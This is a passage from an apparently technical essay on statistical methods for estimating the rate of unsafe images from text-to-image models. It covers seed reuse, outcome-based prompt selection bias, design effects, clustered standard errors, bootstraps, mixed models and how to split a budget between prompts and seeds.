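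Schramowski and colleagues used the same seed and settings for each of the 50 countries in their "japanese body" experiment. This works well for comparing countries, because a seed that tends to produce nudity should do so for all of them. It is less suitable for estimating the 35% average, which depends on those particular noise patterns. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) also reuses its seeds so that it can compare step counts fairly.

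The stored seed looks nearly as good as fresh seeds in the table, but only if nobody chose it for the image it produced.

### Choosing prompts or seeds by their results

Suppose a researcher runs each prompt once and keeps only the prompts that gave an unsafe image. Rerunning those prompts on the same seeds, with everything else unchanged, gives an unsafe rate of 100% because it recreates the same images. On fresh seeds the rate falls, because some prompts were kept only because their first seed happened to give an unsafe image.

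It is possible to say how far. Prompt i survives the selection with probability p_i, so prompts with a high p_i are overrepresented among the survivors. Their expected rate on fresh seeds is, to a close approximation for a long list,

Σ_i p_i² / Σ_i p_i = p̄ + Var(p) / p̄,

where p̄ is the average of p_i over the original list and Var(p) is its variance. If half the prompts have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.1, the original list has a rate of 35%. The kept prompts have a rate of 53% on fresh seeds and 100% on the old ones.

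In the nudity test, for example, 28 of the 200 prompts gave an unsafe image with ESD on the fixed seed. On a benchmark made of those 28, ESD's unsafe rate would be 100% on that seed and about 48% on new seeds, compared with about 13% on new seeds for the full list. Selecting prompts by their result on one seed can also make a model look safer. On a benchmark made of the other 172 prompts, ESD's unsafe rate would be 0% on the fixed seed and 7% on new ones.

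Fresh seeds therefore remove only part of the bias. They give an unbiased estimate of the unsafe-image rate for the prompts that remain, but those prompts still produce unsafe images more often than the original list does.

Six-CD's fixed seed gave a rate of 84.5% for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, against 85.2% on other seeds, so it didn't inflate the rate even though Six-CD also selected its prompts by outcome. Presumably the images used to choose the prompts came from other seeds or another setup.

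I2P includes a seed for each prompt, but it is unclear whether Schramowski and colleagues chose these seeds themselves or took them from Lexica, the gallery that supplied the prompts. Lexica stores the seed, guidance scale and dimensions of every image. I2P's datasheet describes the seed as the one "used in our image generation", which could mean that they chose it. But the datasheet also describes the dataset as including all the information needed to reproduce the original images, which suggests that the seed came from Lexica.

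Both statements would be true if the researchers copied the settings from Lexica and then used them to make their own images. This is the most likely reading, since the file also lists a guidance scale, width and height for each prompt, as it would if the settings came from many different users. In that case, a study that makes one image per I2P prompt with the stored seed may be recreating the image that got the prompt into the list. Because Lexica ranks images by their similarity to a keyword and no detector was involved, the measured rate of unsafe images wouldn't be 100%, but it would probably still be too high.

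The 39% that Schramowski and colleagues reported for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is less exposed to this problem, because they made ten images per prompt and at most one of the ten could match the Lexica picture. Even if the detector flagged that one every time, it would still have flagged about 32% of the others. In a study with one image per prompt, every image could match its Lexica picture, so the bias could be larger. Running all 4,703 prompts once on their stored seeds and once on fresh ones would show how large the bias is.

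To build **T2I-RiskyPrompt**, Zhang and colleagues openly filtered prompts by the images they produced. They started with 12,251 prompts, rewrote them for clarity and removed near-duplicates. They then ran the rest on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX with seeds 666 and 2024, and people checked the four images per prompt. They dropped prompts whose images didn't show the intended risk, and 6,432 prompts remained after all the steps.

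They then scored eight models on the list with the same two seeds, counting a prompt as risky if at least one of its two images was. Unless the settings changed in between, two of the eight, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, were scored on the same images used to choose the prompts. For the other six, the filter still chose the prompts, but it couldn't favor seeds that happened to produce risky images, because another model turns the same seed into a different image.

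Stable Diffusion 3 got the highest score, 92.3%, but FLUX got 88.9%, slightly less than the 90.3% of HiDream, which had no part in the filtering. A comparison with I2P prompts, using one image per prompt from seed 666, is similarly unclear. FLUX's rate was 3.3 times as high on the new list as on I2P, compared with 2.4 times for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.4 times for HiDream. If reusing the seeds raised the two filtering models' scores, the effect was too small to distinguish from other differences between models. Zhang and colleagues take the scores as a sign that more capable models are riskier. That may well be right, but rerunning Stable Diffusion 3 on two new seeds would make its score cleaner evidence.

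### Limits on exact repetition

A stored seed reproduces the original image only if everything else matches. The image size must be the same because it determines how many random numbers the model uses and where each one goes. The model version, sampler and step count must also match, but the fields in I2P's datasheet don't include any of these three.

If the software sets the seed once and then makes a batch of ten images, the second image uses numbers from further along the random sequence, so it differs from the image that the next seed would give. It may also change if someone alters the batch size or runs the prompts in a different order. Giving each image its own seed avoids both problems.

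The same starting noise can produce different images on different hardware or software versions. Computers round their calculations, and different graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A new library version can also change the rounding, or it can change a default setting. The differences are usually tiny at first, but they can grow over dozens of steps, and an image near the detector's threshold can switch from safe to unsafe.

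This is mostly harmless for a study with many fresh seeds, since a rerun should give about the same rate from different images. It matters more when a result depends on particular seeds. If a rerun of an outcome-selected benchmark fails to recreate the original images, its rate will fall toward the fresh-seed rate, and the model will look safer even though it has not improved.

Some hosted services don't let users set a seed, so researchers can't record or reuse the noise for each request. They can still estimate the rate of unsafe images, but nobody can regenerate a disputed image. If the rate changes a month later, it is hard to tell whether the company changed the model or the difference is due to chance.

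## Why images from the same prompt are not independent

When Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts with 16 seeds each, 15.58% of the 4,096 images were unsafe, and they gave a 95% margin of plus or minus 1.11 percentage points. That is the margin for independent images. For a rate p̄ based on N independent images, the interval is

p̄ ± 1.96 · √( p̄(1 − p̄) / N ),

and 15.58% with 4,096 images gives 1.11 points. The paper doesn't name its formula, but this one also reproduces the margins of two other runs on the same prompts, 16.82% ± 1.15 and 15.43% ± 1.11.

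Images from one prompt are not independent, because they share that prompt's probability of producing an unsafe image. Of the prompts, 57% never produced an unsafe image, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did. Only counts of 147, 103 and 6 prompts fit these percentages. The 6 prompts that always produced unsafe images account for 96 of the 638 unsafe images, and the 103 that sometimes did account for the other 542, or about five each.

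### Splitting the variance

Pick a prompt at random, make one image and label it 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe. The variance of that label is p̄(1 − p̄), and it has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p_i) + average of p_i(1 − p_i).

The between-prompt part, Var(p_i), measures how much the probability of an unsafe image varies across prompts. The within-prompt part measures how much labels vary among images from the same prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of language-model test scores the same way, with questions in place of prompts.

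The intraclass correlation is the between-prompt share:

r = Var(p_i) / ( p̄(1 − p̄) ).

r is also the correlation between the labels of two images from the same prompt. It is 0 if every prompt has the same p_i, and 1 if every prompt is either always safe or always unsafe. In one of Miller's examples, the values of p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes r one third.

Two lists of prompts can have the same unsafe rate and very different values of r. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, describes language models that averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. On the table questions, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions.

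### The design effect

Now take n prompts with K images each. The variance of the per-image rate is

Var(R_image) = Var(p_i) / n + [average of p_i(1 − p_i)] / (nK).

More images per prompt shrink only the second term. Substituting r gives

Var(R_image) = [ p̄(1 − p̄) / (nK) ] · [ 1 + (K − 1) r ].

The first bracket is the variance for nK independent images, and the second is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. Textbooks usually write m for the number of images per prompt, so the factor becomes 1 + (m − 1)r. The design effect is 1 when r = 0, so clustering does not raise the variance, and K when r = 1, so sixteen images of a prompt provide no more information than one.

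### Three margins for the same images

The paper doesn't report r, so the figures below are calculated from its published shares. They depend on an assumption about how the p_i vary.

A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of unsafe images per prompt then follows a beta-binomial distribution, with

p̄ = α / (α + β) and r = 1 / (α + β + 1).

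The chance that a prompt gives no unsafe image in K tries is the product of (β + j) / (α + β + j) for j = 0, …, K − 1. Setting the mean to 15.58% and the chance of no unsafe image in 16 tries to 57% gives α ≈ 0.16, β ≈ 0.88 and r ≈ 0.49. The fitted model predicts that about four prompts would always fail, but six did.

With an r of 0.49, the chance that the second image from a prompt is unsafe rises from 16% to 57% if the first is unsafe, and falls to 8% if the first is safe.

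The design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.49, or about 8.4, so for estimating the rate on prompts of this kind, the 4,096 images are worth about 490 independent ones. The same data support different margins for different purposes:

| What varies if someone repeats the study | Variance of the rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same 256 prompts | p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − r) / (nK) | 0.8 points |
| 4,096 independent images | p̄(1 − p̄) / (nK) | 1.1 points |
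| New seeds and new prompts of the same kind | p̄(1 − p̄)[1 + (K − 1)r] / (nK) | 3.2 points |

The published margin is too wide for the first row and only about a third as wide as it should be for the last row, where 94% of the variance comes from the choice of prompts.

The margin of 1.11 points is wrong for both new seeds and new prompts, whether or not the distribution is a beta. The variance between prompts is smallest if the 103 mixed prompts each had five or six unsafe images, which gives an r of 0.28. It is largest if nearly all of them had either one or fifteen, which gives an r of 0.80. Across that range, the margin is 0.5 to 0.9 points for new seeds and 2.5 to 4.0 points for new prompts.

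For comparison, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured r for AI agents that answered each question 64 times in most cases, and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. They treat a high r as desirable because it means the agent is consistent. For unsafe images, a high r is neither good nor bad. It means the unsafe images are concentrated in relatively few prompts, which a filter might block, whereas a low r means they are spread over many prompts that fail occasionally.

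### Describing a prompt set or generalizing beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the guidance that NIST summarizes, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For images, these measures correspond to the top and bottom rows of the table, respectively.

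If a company worries about 256 particular prompts and reruns them before every release, it can use the narrower margin of 0.8 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to a driving test whose questions are public. Most researchers want to draw a broader conclusion, such as how a model behaves on adversarial prompts in general, so they need the wider margin.

Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't show how much the rate of unsafe images would vary with different prompts. If a researcher runs the full prompt list five times and reports the average plus or minus the standard deviation of the five rates, that standard deviation reflects only the variation between runs on the same prompts. For this reason, *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, warns readers not to treat its spread of under 0.5 points across three seeds as a confidence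 interval.

The main results of Friedrich and colleagues come from 10,000 prompts with one image each, so K is 1 and the design effect is 1. The formula for independent images is therefore correct even for generalizing beyond those prompts. For the same kind of model, their estimate is 16.6%, with a margin of about 0.7 points, compared with 3.2 points from 256 prompts.

The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample from the population of interest. If the 256 prompts are a random sample of the 10,000, the margin of 3.2 points applies to the rate of unsafe images on the full list. No margin accounts for the difference between that list, which is 90% adversarial, and the prompts of ordinary users.

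### Cluster-robust standard errors

In practice a researcher has the individual labels and doesn't need to assume a beta distribution. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. In the notation for images, with prompts as the clusters, the squared standard error is

SE² = [ 1 / (nK)² ] · Σ_i [ Σ_k (Y_ik − p̄) ]².

One way to account for the dependence between images from the same prompt is to add up their deviations from the mean before squaring. If all sixteen images from a prompt are unsafe, each deviation is about 0.84. They add up to 13.5, which contributes 182 to the sum over prompts. The formula for independent images squares each deviation before adding, which gives about 11 for the same prompt. When a prompt produces both safe and unsafe images, the positive and negative deviations partly cancel.

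When every prompt has the same number of images, the standard error of the overall flagged share is simply the standard deviation of the n prompts' flagged shares divided by √n. Within-prompt noise needs no separate term because the variation among those shares already includes it.

The correction is sometimes large in Miller's real examples. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The ratio is about 2.9 for the 256 prompts.

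It is easy to treat repeated outputs as independent by mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues give a standard error for repeated runs that divides by the total number of answers, as if all were independent, although their variance formula later in the paper correctly includes a between-question term. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors from a table of individual results. It was written for language-model tests, but the same calculation works for images.

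The labels also give r directly. Let p̂_i be the flagged share of prompt i, and calculate

B = K · Σ_i (p̂_i − p̄)² / (n − 1),

W = K · Σ_i p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) / ( n(K − 1) ),

r̂ = (B − W) / ( B + (K − 1)W ).

The subtraction matters when each prompt has few seeds. Shares based on three or four images differ by chance even if every prompt has the same p_i, so a researcher who uses the raw variance of these shares as Var(p_i) will overestimate r.

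An any-of-K rate needs no correction for several images per prompt, because each prompt contributes a single yes or no. In the example, this rate is 42.6%, with a margin of 6.1 points for new prompts.

Prompts can also form clusters, like the questions about a single passage in Miller's reading tests. Schramowski and colleagues collected I2P with 26 searches, and prompts from the same search may resemble each other. Their "japanese body" prompts differ by a single word. If related prompts tend to fail together, even the prompt-level margin is too narrow, and each group of related prompts should be treated as one cluster. I2P would then have few clusters. Its largest groupings are its seven categories, and seven clusters are probably too few for a reliable standard error.

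Some of Miller's advice doesn't apply to image generators. For a multiple-choice question, one can sometimes read the probability of the correct answer directly from the language model instead of sampling answers. One can't read p_i from an image generator this way, so one has to generate images and count the unsafe ones. Miller's warning against lowering a language model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, does apply. Lowering the temperature can make results steadier, but it changes the behavior being tested. Changing the guidance scale to get steadier images would have the same drawback.

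### The bootstrap over prompts

The bootstrap estimates the margin of error by simulation. It draws 256 prompts at random from the original 256, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all sixteen images for each prompt drawn and calculates the rate. It repeats this a thousand times or more and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates.

The margin depends on what one resamples. In the example, resampling whole prompts gives about 3.2 points. Resampling individual images from the pool of 4,096 gives 1.1 again, because it separates images that share a prompt. Keeping every prompt and resampling only its images gives about 0.8.

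Some studies of image generators already do this properly. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), which trains a system to rewrite prompts, averages each score over three images per prompt and then resamples the prompts 1,000 times. It notes that its intervals don't account for errors by the automatic scorers. Likewise, none of the margins in this section account for detector errors. *ContextBias* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated images, resamples the roles described in its prompts rather than single images.

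Xue and colleagues use a bootstrap for the expected maximum. The standard deviation they report describes how much the worst of 25 prompts varies from draw to draw, so it is not a margin of error for the model's unsafe rate.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average because the clustered formula gives the same answer. Bootstrapping is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the expected maximum.

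If all prompts share the same seeds, the images also cluster by seed. The pigeonhole bootstrap handles this by resampling prompts and seeds separately. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that the method gives reasonable variances even for very uneven data, though it counts the leftover noise about three times instead of once. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), no exact bootstrap exists for such crossed data, so one has to accept a slightly wide margin of error. For the 256 prompts, where differences between prompts dominate, the excess would be less than half a point. With two shared seeds, as in T2I-RiskyPrompt, resampling the seeds would provide very little information.

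### Mixed-effects logistic models

The alternative is to model the labels. A mixed-effects logistic model with crossed prompt and seed effects is

log( p_ik / (1 − p_ik) ) = μ + a_i + b_k,

where p_ik is the chance that prompt i gives an unsafe image with seed k. The effect a_i makes some prompts riskier than others, and b_k does the same for seeds. Both come from normal distributions centered on zero, and the software estimates their variances. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) fits a model of this form to 72 separately trained language models, with one effect for each test item and one for each training run.

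The seed effect b_k can be estimated only if the same seeds are reused across prompts. If every image has its own seed, the statistical model can't separate b_k from chance. The model also assumes that a seed shifts the log-odds of all prompts by the same amount. If a seed makes portraits riskier and landscapes safer, the model treats most of that difference as noise.

Such models can include the guidance scale or the sampler as terms, and they can handle unequal numbers of images per prompt. Keller and colleagues found that these models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did on language-model tests. However, they rely on extra assumptions that have to be checked.

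Fitting the model without seed effects to the 256 prompts, again from the published shares alone, gives μ ≈ −4.0 and a standard deviation of about 3.5 for the prompt effects. The model predicts about six prompts that always fail, as observed, so it fits slightly better than the beta distribution. Converting μ back to a probability gives 1.8%, which is the unsafe probability of the median prompt but is easy to misread as the per-image rate. Recovering the per-image rate of 15.6% requires averaging over all prompts.

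The software may also report that prompts account for 79% of the variance, which is their share on the log-odds scale. On the scale of safe and unsafe labels, r is about 0.54, which gives margins of 0.8 points for new seeds and 3.4 for new prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) points out this difference between the scales. The design effect should be calculated from the smaller number. The paper also reports that, on simulated data with weak clustering, a linear version of the model sometimes estimated the cluster variance as exactly zero and so treated all the answers as independent. Comparing the result with a clustered standard error would reveal this error.

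### Five training seeds by five generation seeds

Friedrich and colleagues also measured the effect of seeds on a larger scale. They trained a model five times on the filtered images and five times on the original images, 1.2% of which were unsafe. Within each set of five runs, they changed only the training seed. Each of the ten models made 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds. The table shows the unsafe rates in percent.

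| Training images | Training seed | Gen. seed 42 | Gen. seed 137 | Gen. seed 314 | Gen. seed 789 | Gen. seed 1331 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| Original | 137 | 21.8 | 20.8 | 21.9 | 22.0 | 21.6 |
| Original | 314 | 22.0 | 21.1 | 22.7 | 21.6 | 20.8 |
| Original | 789 | 22.4 | 21.9 | 22.9 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
| Original | 1331 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 22.9 | 22.0 | 20.9 |
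| Filtered | 42 | 16.6 | 11.4 | 19.5 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| Filtered | 137 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 19.9 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| Filtered | 314 | 19.5 | 18.7 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 17.8 |
| Filtered | 789 | 18.8 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 17.4 |
| Filtered | 1331 | 19.6 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 18.7 |

For the original images, the paper attributes 6% of the variance among the 25 rates to the training seed and 50% to the generation seed. For the filtered images, it attributes 55% to the training seed and 23% to the generation seed. The remaining variance in both cases is residual.

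The data behind these shares have a problem. In both halves of the table, the first row and the first column contain the same five numbers in the same order. With 10,000 images per cell, that can't plausibly be a coincidence. The training seeds and generation seeds have the same labels, so someone may have copied one set of results into both places.

This affects the most striking result in the table. For the filtered model with training seed 42, the rate appears to range from 11.4% to 19.6% depending on the generation seed alone. Chance can't explain an eight-point gap, because the standard error of each rate is at most about 0.4 points. But the same numbers appear as the rates of five different trained models on generation seed 42, where they look more plausible. For instance, the 11.4% is closer to most of the other rates for training seed 137 than to the other rates for training seed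 42.

It isn't clear that training seed 137 produces an unusually safe model. The filtered model trained with that seed has an unsafe rate between 11.4% and 14.0% on four generation seeds, but 19.9% on the fifth. Friedrich and colleagues later retrained on the filtered images with training seeds 42 and 137, on different hardware, and the two models had rates of 15.62% and 15.60% on 4,000 of the prompts.

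The shares would need care even if every cell were right. They match what you get by dividing the variance of the five row or column averages by the variance of all 25 cells. Averaging five cells still leaves a fifth of their random variance, so a seed with no effect would get a share of about 20%. The 6% for the training seed is therefore no evidence of an effect, and the 23% for the generation seed of the filtered models is little evidence of one. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), which splits the variance of language-model scores in a similar way, warns that such a residual contains interactions as well as chance, for example a generation seed that is risky for one trained model and not for another.

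The paper calculates its 95% intervals for the averages, 21.5% to 22.1% for the original images and 16.7% to 18.8% for the filtered ones, as if the 25 cells were independent. But cells in one row share a trained model. Treating the five trained models as the sample widens the filtered interval to about 15.2% to 20.2%. For the original images, the rate varies more across generation seeds, and using those as the sample gives 21.2% to 22.4%. The intervals still don't overlap, so the conclusion that filtering lowers the unsafe rate holds. However, five clusters is close to the minimum for this sort of calculation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five as descriptive only.

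Without the duplicated row and column, four training seeds and four generation seeds remain for each kind of training data. Generation seed 314 gives the highest rate for seven of the eight remaining models, which suggests that a seed can shift the unsafe rates of many prompts in the same direction. For the original images, the standard deviation between generation seeds is about 0.6 points after subtracting the residual scatter. This is a rough estimate of σ, the spread of the seeds' own unsafe rates, and is far below the four to five points implied by the counting experiment by Li and colleagues. If it holds more generally, the choice of seed would typically cause an error of about half a point in a study that uses one fixed seed for all its prompts, and sharing 16 seeds among the 256 prompts would add almost nothing to the 3.2-point margin.

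## How many prompts and how many seeds to use

The 256-prompt experiment has a margin of 3.2 points for new prompts mainly because of how it divides its 4,096 images. For a fixed total, the number of images per prompt, K, affects the variance of the per-image rate only through the design effect, 1 + (K − 1)r. Unless r is zero, the variance is smallest at K = 1. If Friedrich and colleagues had run 4,096 prompts with one image each, their published margin of 1.11 points would have been correct. They had a good reason not to, since they wanted to know whether the same prompts fail every time, which one image per prompt can't show.

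The same rule holds for language models. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, tasks differ from each other five times as much as runs of the same task do. With 400 runs in total, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the rule of one response per prompt for its own estimator, assuming that extra prompts don't use up any of the budget.

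*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With the same number of model calls, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on a 30-question pilot. The plan used new questions until the pool ran out, then new wordings of the same questions.

Repeating each prompt can reduce the variance of the estimate by a factor of at most 1/r. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this limit the variance ceiling. They ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median ceiling of 1.34, so even unlimited runs would narrow the typical model's margin of error by only 14%. Images vary more from run to run, so repetition helps more. With r = 0.49, the 256 prompts would have a margin of 4.4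 points with one image each and 3.2 with sixteen, but no number of images would bring it below 3.1.

The advice changes if the goal is to estimate the rate on one particular list of prompts. One should then run every prompt on the list, so that differences between prompts no longer add any error. I2P, for example, has 4,703 prompts, and after running them all, one can only add seeds.

### Prompts that resemble each other

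Extra prompts help less if they are variations on a few themes. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on math problems made by changing details in templates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. An image study that fills ten sentence templates with different nationalities or occupations would presumably get a less precise estimate too.

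Qiu could predict the loss of precision from a pilot on separate questions. The pilot implied that using ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. Correcting for the loss afterwards worked less well. A bootstrap over the ten templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. Coverage fell to 53% with programming tasks from two software projects, and to zero with tasks from a single project, because differences between projects can't be estimated from one project.

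The pilot can use existing results. For the programming tasks, published results from ten earlier systems predicted the loss for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. For images, the I2P file lists how many of ten Stable Diffusion images were flagged for each prompt, so a researcher can estimate r before generating any images.

### When a prompt costs more than an image

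Prompts aren't always free. If a prompt costs c times as much as an image, n prompts with K images each cost n(c + K), measured in images. For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to

(c + K) · [ r + (1 − r)/K ] = cr + (1 − r) + rK + c(1 − r)/K.

The term rK grows with K because less money is left for prompts, while c(1 − r)/K shrinks because the noise within each prompt averages out. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

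K* = √( c(1 − r) / r ).

Zhou and colleagues use this formula for programming problems. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) uses it to choose the number of patients per therapy group.

With r = 0.49, the best number of seeds, K*, is about one for c = 1 and about five for c = 20. Other prompt lists may have a similar r. Fitting a beta distribution to the two I2P rates that Xue and colleagues report for each model gives an r of about 0.50 for FLUX and 0.52 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. When r is one half, K* is the square root of c.

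The number of images per prompt, K, doesn't have to be exactly optimal. At c = 20, any K from two to ten keeps the margin within about 5% of the best one. A single image per prompt makes the margin 19% wider than the best, and sixteen make it 13% wider.

Estimating c is harder. Friedrich and colleagues generated about a million images in roughly 142 GPU-hours and ran four safety classifiers on them in another 44, which is about 0.7 seconds per image. At $3 per GPU-hour, an image costs about a twentieth of a cent. If a person earning $30 an hour takes a minute to write and check each prompt, c is around 900 and K* is about 30. Generating five images per prompt instead would widen the margin by only 7%. For prompts downloaded from an existing list, c is practically zero. If people have to label every image, c may fall to around one, even for handwritten prompts.

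The formula also needs r, which a researcher may not know yet. Candel and van Breukelen suggest planning for the highest plausible value, which guarantees the required precision even in the worst case. Without the beta assumption, r for the 256 prompts could be anywhere between 0.28 and 0.80. With c = 20, K* is about seven at r = 0.28 and about two at r = 0.80, so the cautious choice is two.

### Questions that need more seeds

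An any-of-K rate needs at least K images per prompt, but usually not many more. Under the beta fit, 410 prompts with ten images each would give an any-of-10 rate with a margin of about 4.7 points. The 256 prompts with sixteen images each would give a margin of at least 5.1 points, with almost the same total number of images. Planning is also less reliable for these rates. Qiu used the design effect from the pilot to widen the intervals for pass@16, the counterpart of any-of-16 for language models. The widened intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with 10.

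Ranking prompts takes more seeds still. If one prompt has p = 0.2 and another p = 0.4, and each gets ten images, the riskier prompt fails to come out ahead 22% of the time, counting ties. With 50 images each, this falls to about 2%. For a whole list, the share of the variance in the prompts' flagged rates that reflects real differences is

Kr / [ 1 + (K − 1) r ],

or 49% for one image, 83% for five and 91% for ten, if r is 0.49. *Measured or Real?* (2026) estimates the same kind of reliability for the difficulty of science questions. For every language model tested, it was at most 0.65 with one way of presenting the questions. Averaging over 32 ways raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

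The most seeds are needed to find prompts that seldom fail. Ten seeds still miss a prompt with p = 0.05 about 60% of the time. To see an unsafe image with 95% probability, one needs

K ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is 59 seeds for p = 0.05 and 299 for p = 0.01. A handy approximation is 3/p.

Sixteen clean images are therefore weak evidence that a prompt can't produce an unsafe one. Under the beta fit, about 15 of the 147 prompts that never failed would produce at least one unsafe image with another sixteen seeds. This prediction depends heavily on the shape of the beta curve near zero, and some of those prompts may be incapable of failing.

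None of this matters for the per-image rate. If a thousand prompts each have a 5% chance of producing an unsafe image, running each once produces about 50 unsafe images. That gives the correct rate of 5%, even though the results can't show that the other 950 prompts are equally risky.

Estimating r takes at least two images for some prompts. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, two or three runs on half the problems gave an estimate of r for the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Not every prompt has to be repeated. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, took one recorded run for each of 880 programming tasks and a second run for 220 of them, chosen at random. They used the disagreements between paired runs to calculate a confidence interval for the average over all 4,400 recorded runs. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this interval was narrower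 on average than one from 1,100 randomly drawn runs, with a median reduction in width of 31%.

The equivalent for I2P would be one image for every prompt and a second for a random quarter of the prompts, or 5,879 images in all. Cheng and colleagues' method gives an interval for a fixed list of prompts, so the interval wouldn't cover new ones.

### Screening first and resampling later

A two-stage design runs every prompt on a few seeds, then generates most of the images from the prompts that look risky. If most prompts are safe, running all of them on 59 seeds seems unnecessary. The two-stage design is a sensible way to find bad prompts, but it easily produces wrong rates.

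For example, a list of 1,000 prompts might include 900 that each produce an unsafe image 2% of the time and 100 that do so 50% of the time, so the rate for the list is 6.8%. A researcher makes two images per prompt and keeps every prompt with at least one unsafe image. On average, this keeps 75 of the risky prompts and 36 of the others. Of the images made during screening for the kept prompts, 61% are unsafe, but the rate for the same prompts on new seeds is 35%.

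Benchmarks that choose prompts by their results have the same bias. Adding fresh images reduces it but doesn't remove it. With eight more images per prompt, the average over all ten is 40%, which is still too high. The final estimate for the kept prompts should therefore use only the fresh images. The same applies to studies that select I2P's "hard" prompts, because the ten images used to assign that label were the screening stage.

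The 35% is also no estimate for the full list. The 889 dropped prompts include 25 of the risky ones and account for 44% of the total risk. There are two simple ways to get the list's rate:

- use all 2,000 screening images, including those of the dropped prompts, since no selection had taken place when they were made;
- make fresh images for the kept prompts and for a random sample of the dropped ones, then weight the two rates by 111 and 889.

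A more refined approach varies the number of images per prompt. *Neyman allocation*, a rule from survey sampling, makes that number proportional to the standard deviation of the prompt's results, which for safe/unsafe labels is √(p_i(1 − p_i)). *Position* (2025), a paper on the foundations of AI evaluation, proposes estimating this standard deviation with a small pilot for each question and counting the pilot toward the question's total.

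Allocating images by estimated standard deviation can badly bias the results when labels are safe/unsafe and the pilot is small. A prompt with a true unsafe rate of 5% has a 77% chance of producing only safe images in a five-image pilot. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no more images. If it gets 45 more whenever the pilot includes an unsafe image, the expected estimate from all its images is 1.5%, less than a third of the true rate. Giving every prompt some new images after the pilot, and estimating the rate from those alone, avoids this bias.

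Cheng and colleagues choose all their repeats before looking at any results, and they warn that their guarantee doesn't automatically extend to repeats chosen afterwards.

In a sequential design, the evaluator decides after each image whether to continue. For an any-of-K rate, they can stop generating images for a prompt at the first unsafe one, because further images can't change the result. For the 256 prompts, this would take about 11 images per prompt on average instead of 16, again under the beta fit. However, the share of a prompt's images that are unsafe then overestimates p_i on average. For a prompt with p_i = 0.5, that share averages 69%.

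Stopping the whole study once the margin looks favorable causes a similar problem, since a researcher who checks the results often enough will eventually see a favorable one by chance. The researcher has to either fix the budget in advance or use an interval that stays valid under repeated checking.

### Designs in use

The table compares several designs. For comparability, all margins assume an unsafe rate of 15.6% and an r of 0.49, so they aren't the margins of the actual studies. The 1,000-by-5 design is included as a middle option. The 4,703-by-1 example is from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ESD. It reports 796 images with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, or 17% if each prompt had one image.

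| Prompts × images | Example | Margin, new prompts | Margin, same list | Can estimate | Can't estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | Friedrich and colleagues, main results | 0.7 | 0.5 | Per-image rate, also by category | Any-of-K rates, r, risk of single prompts |
| 4,703 × 1 | Gandikota and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.7 | Per-image rate | Any-of-K rates, r, risk of single prompts |
| 4,703 × 10 | Schramowski and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.2 | Any-of-k rates up to 10, r, a rough ranking | Which prompts fail rarely |
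| 6,432 × 2 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.4 | Any-of-2 rate, r | Reliable ranking, effect of the two shared seeds |
| 1,000 × 5 | | 1.7 | 0.7 | Any-of-k rates up to 5, r | Any-of-10 rate, which prompts fail rarely |
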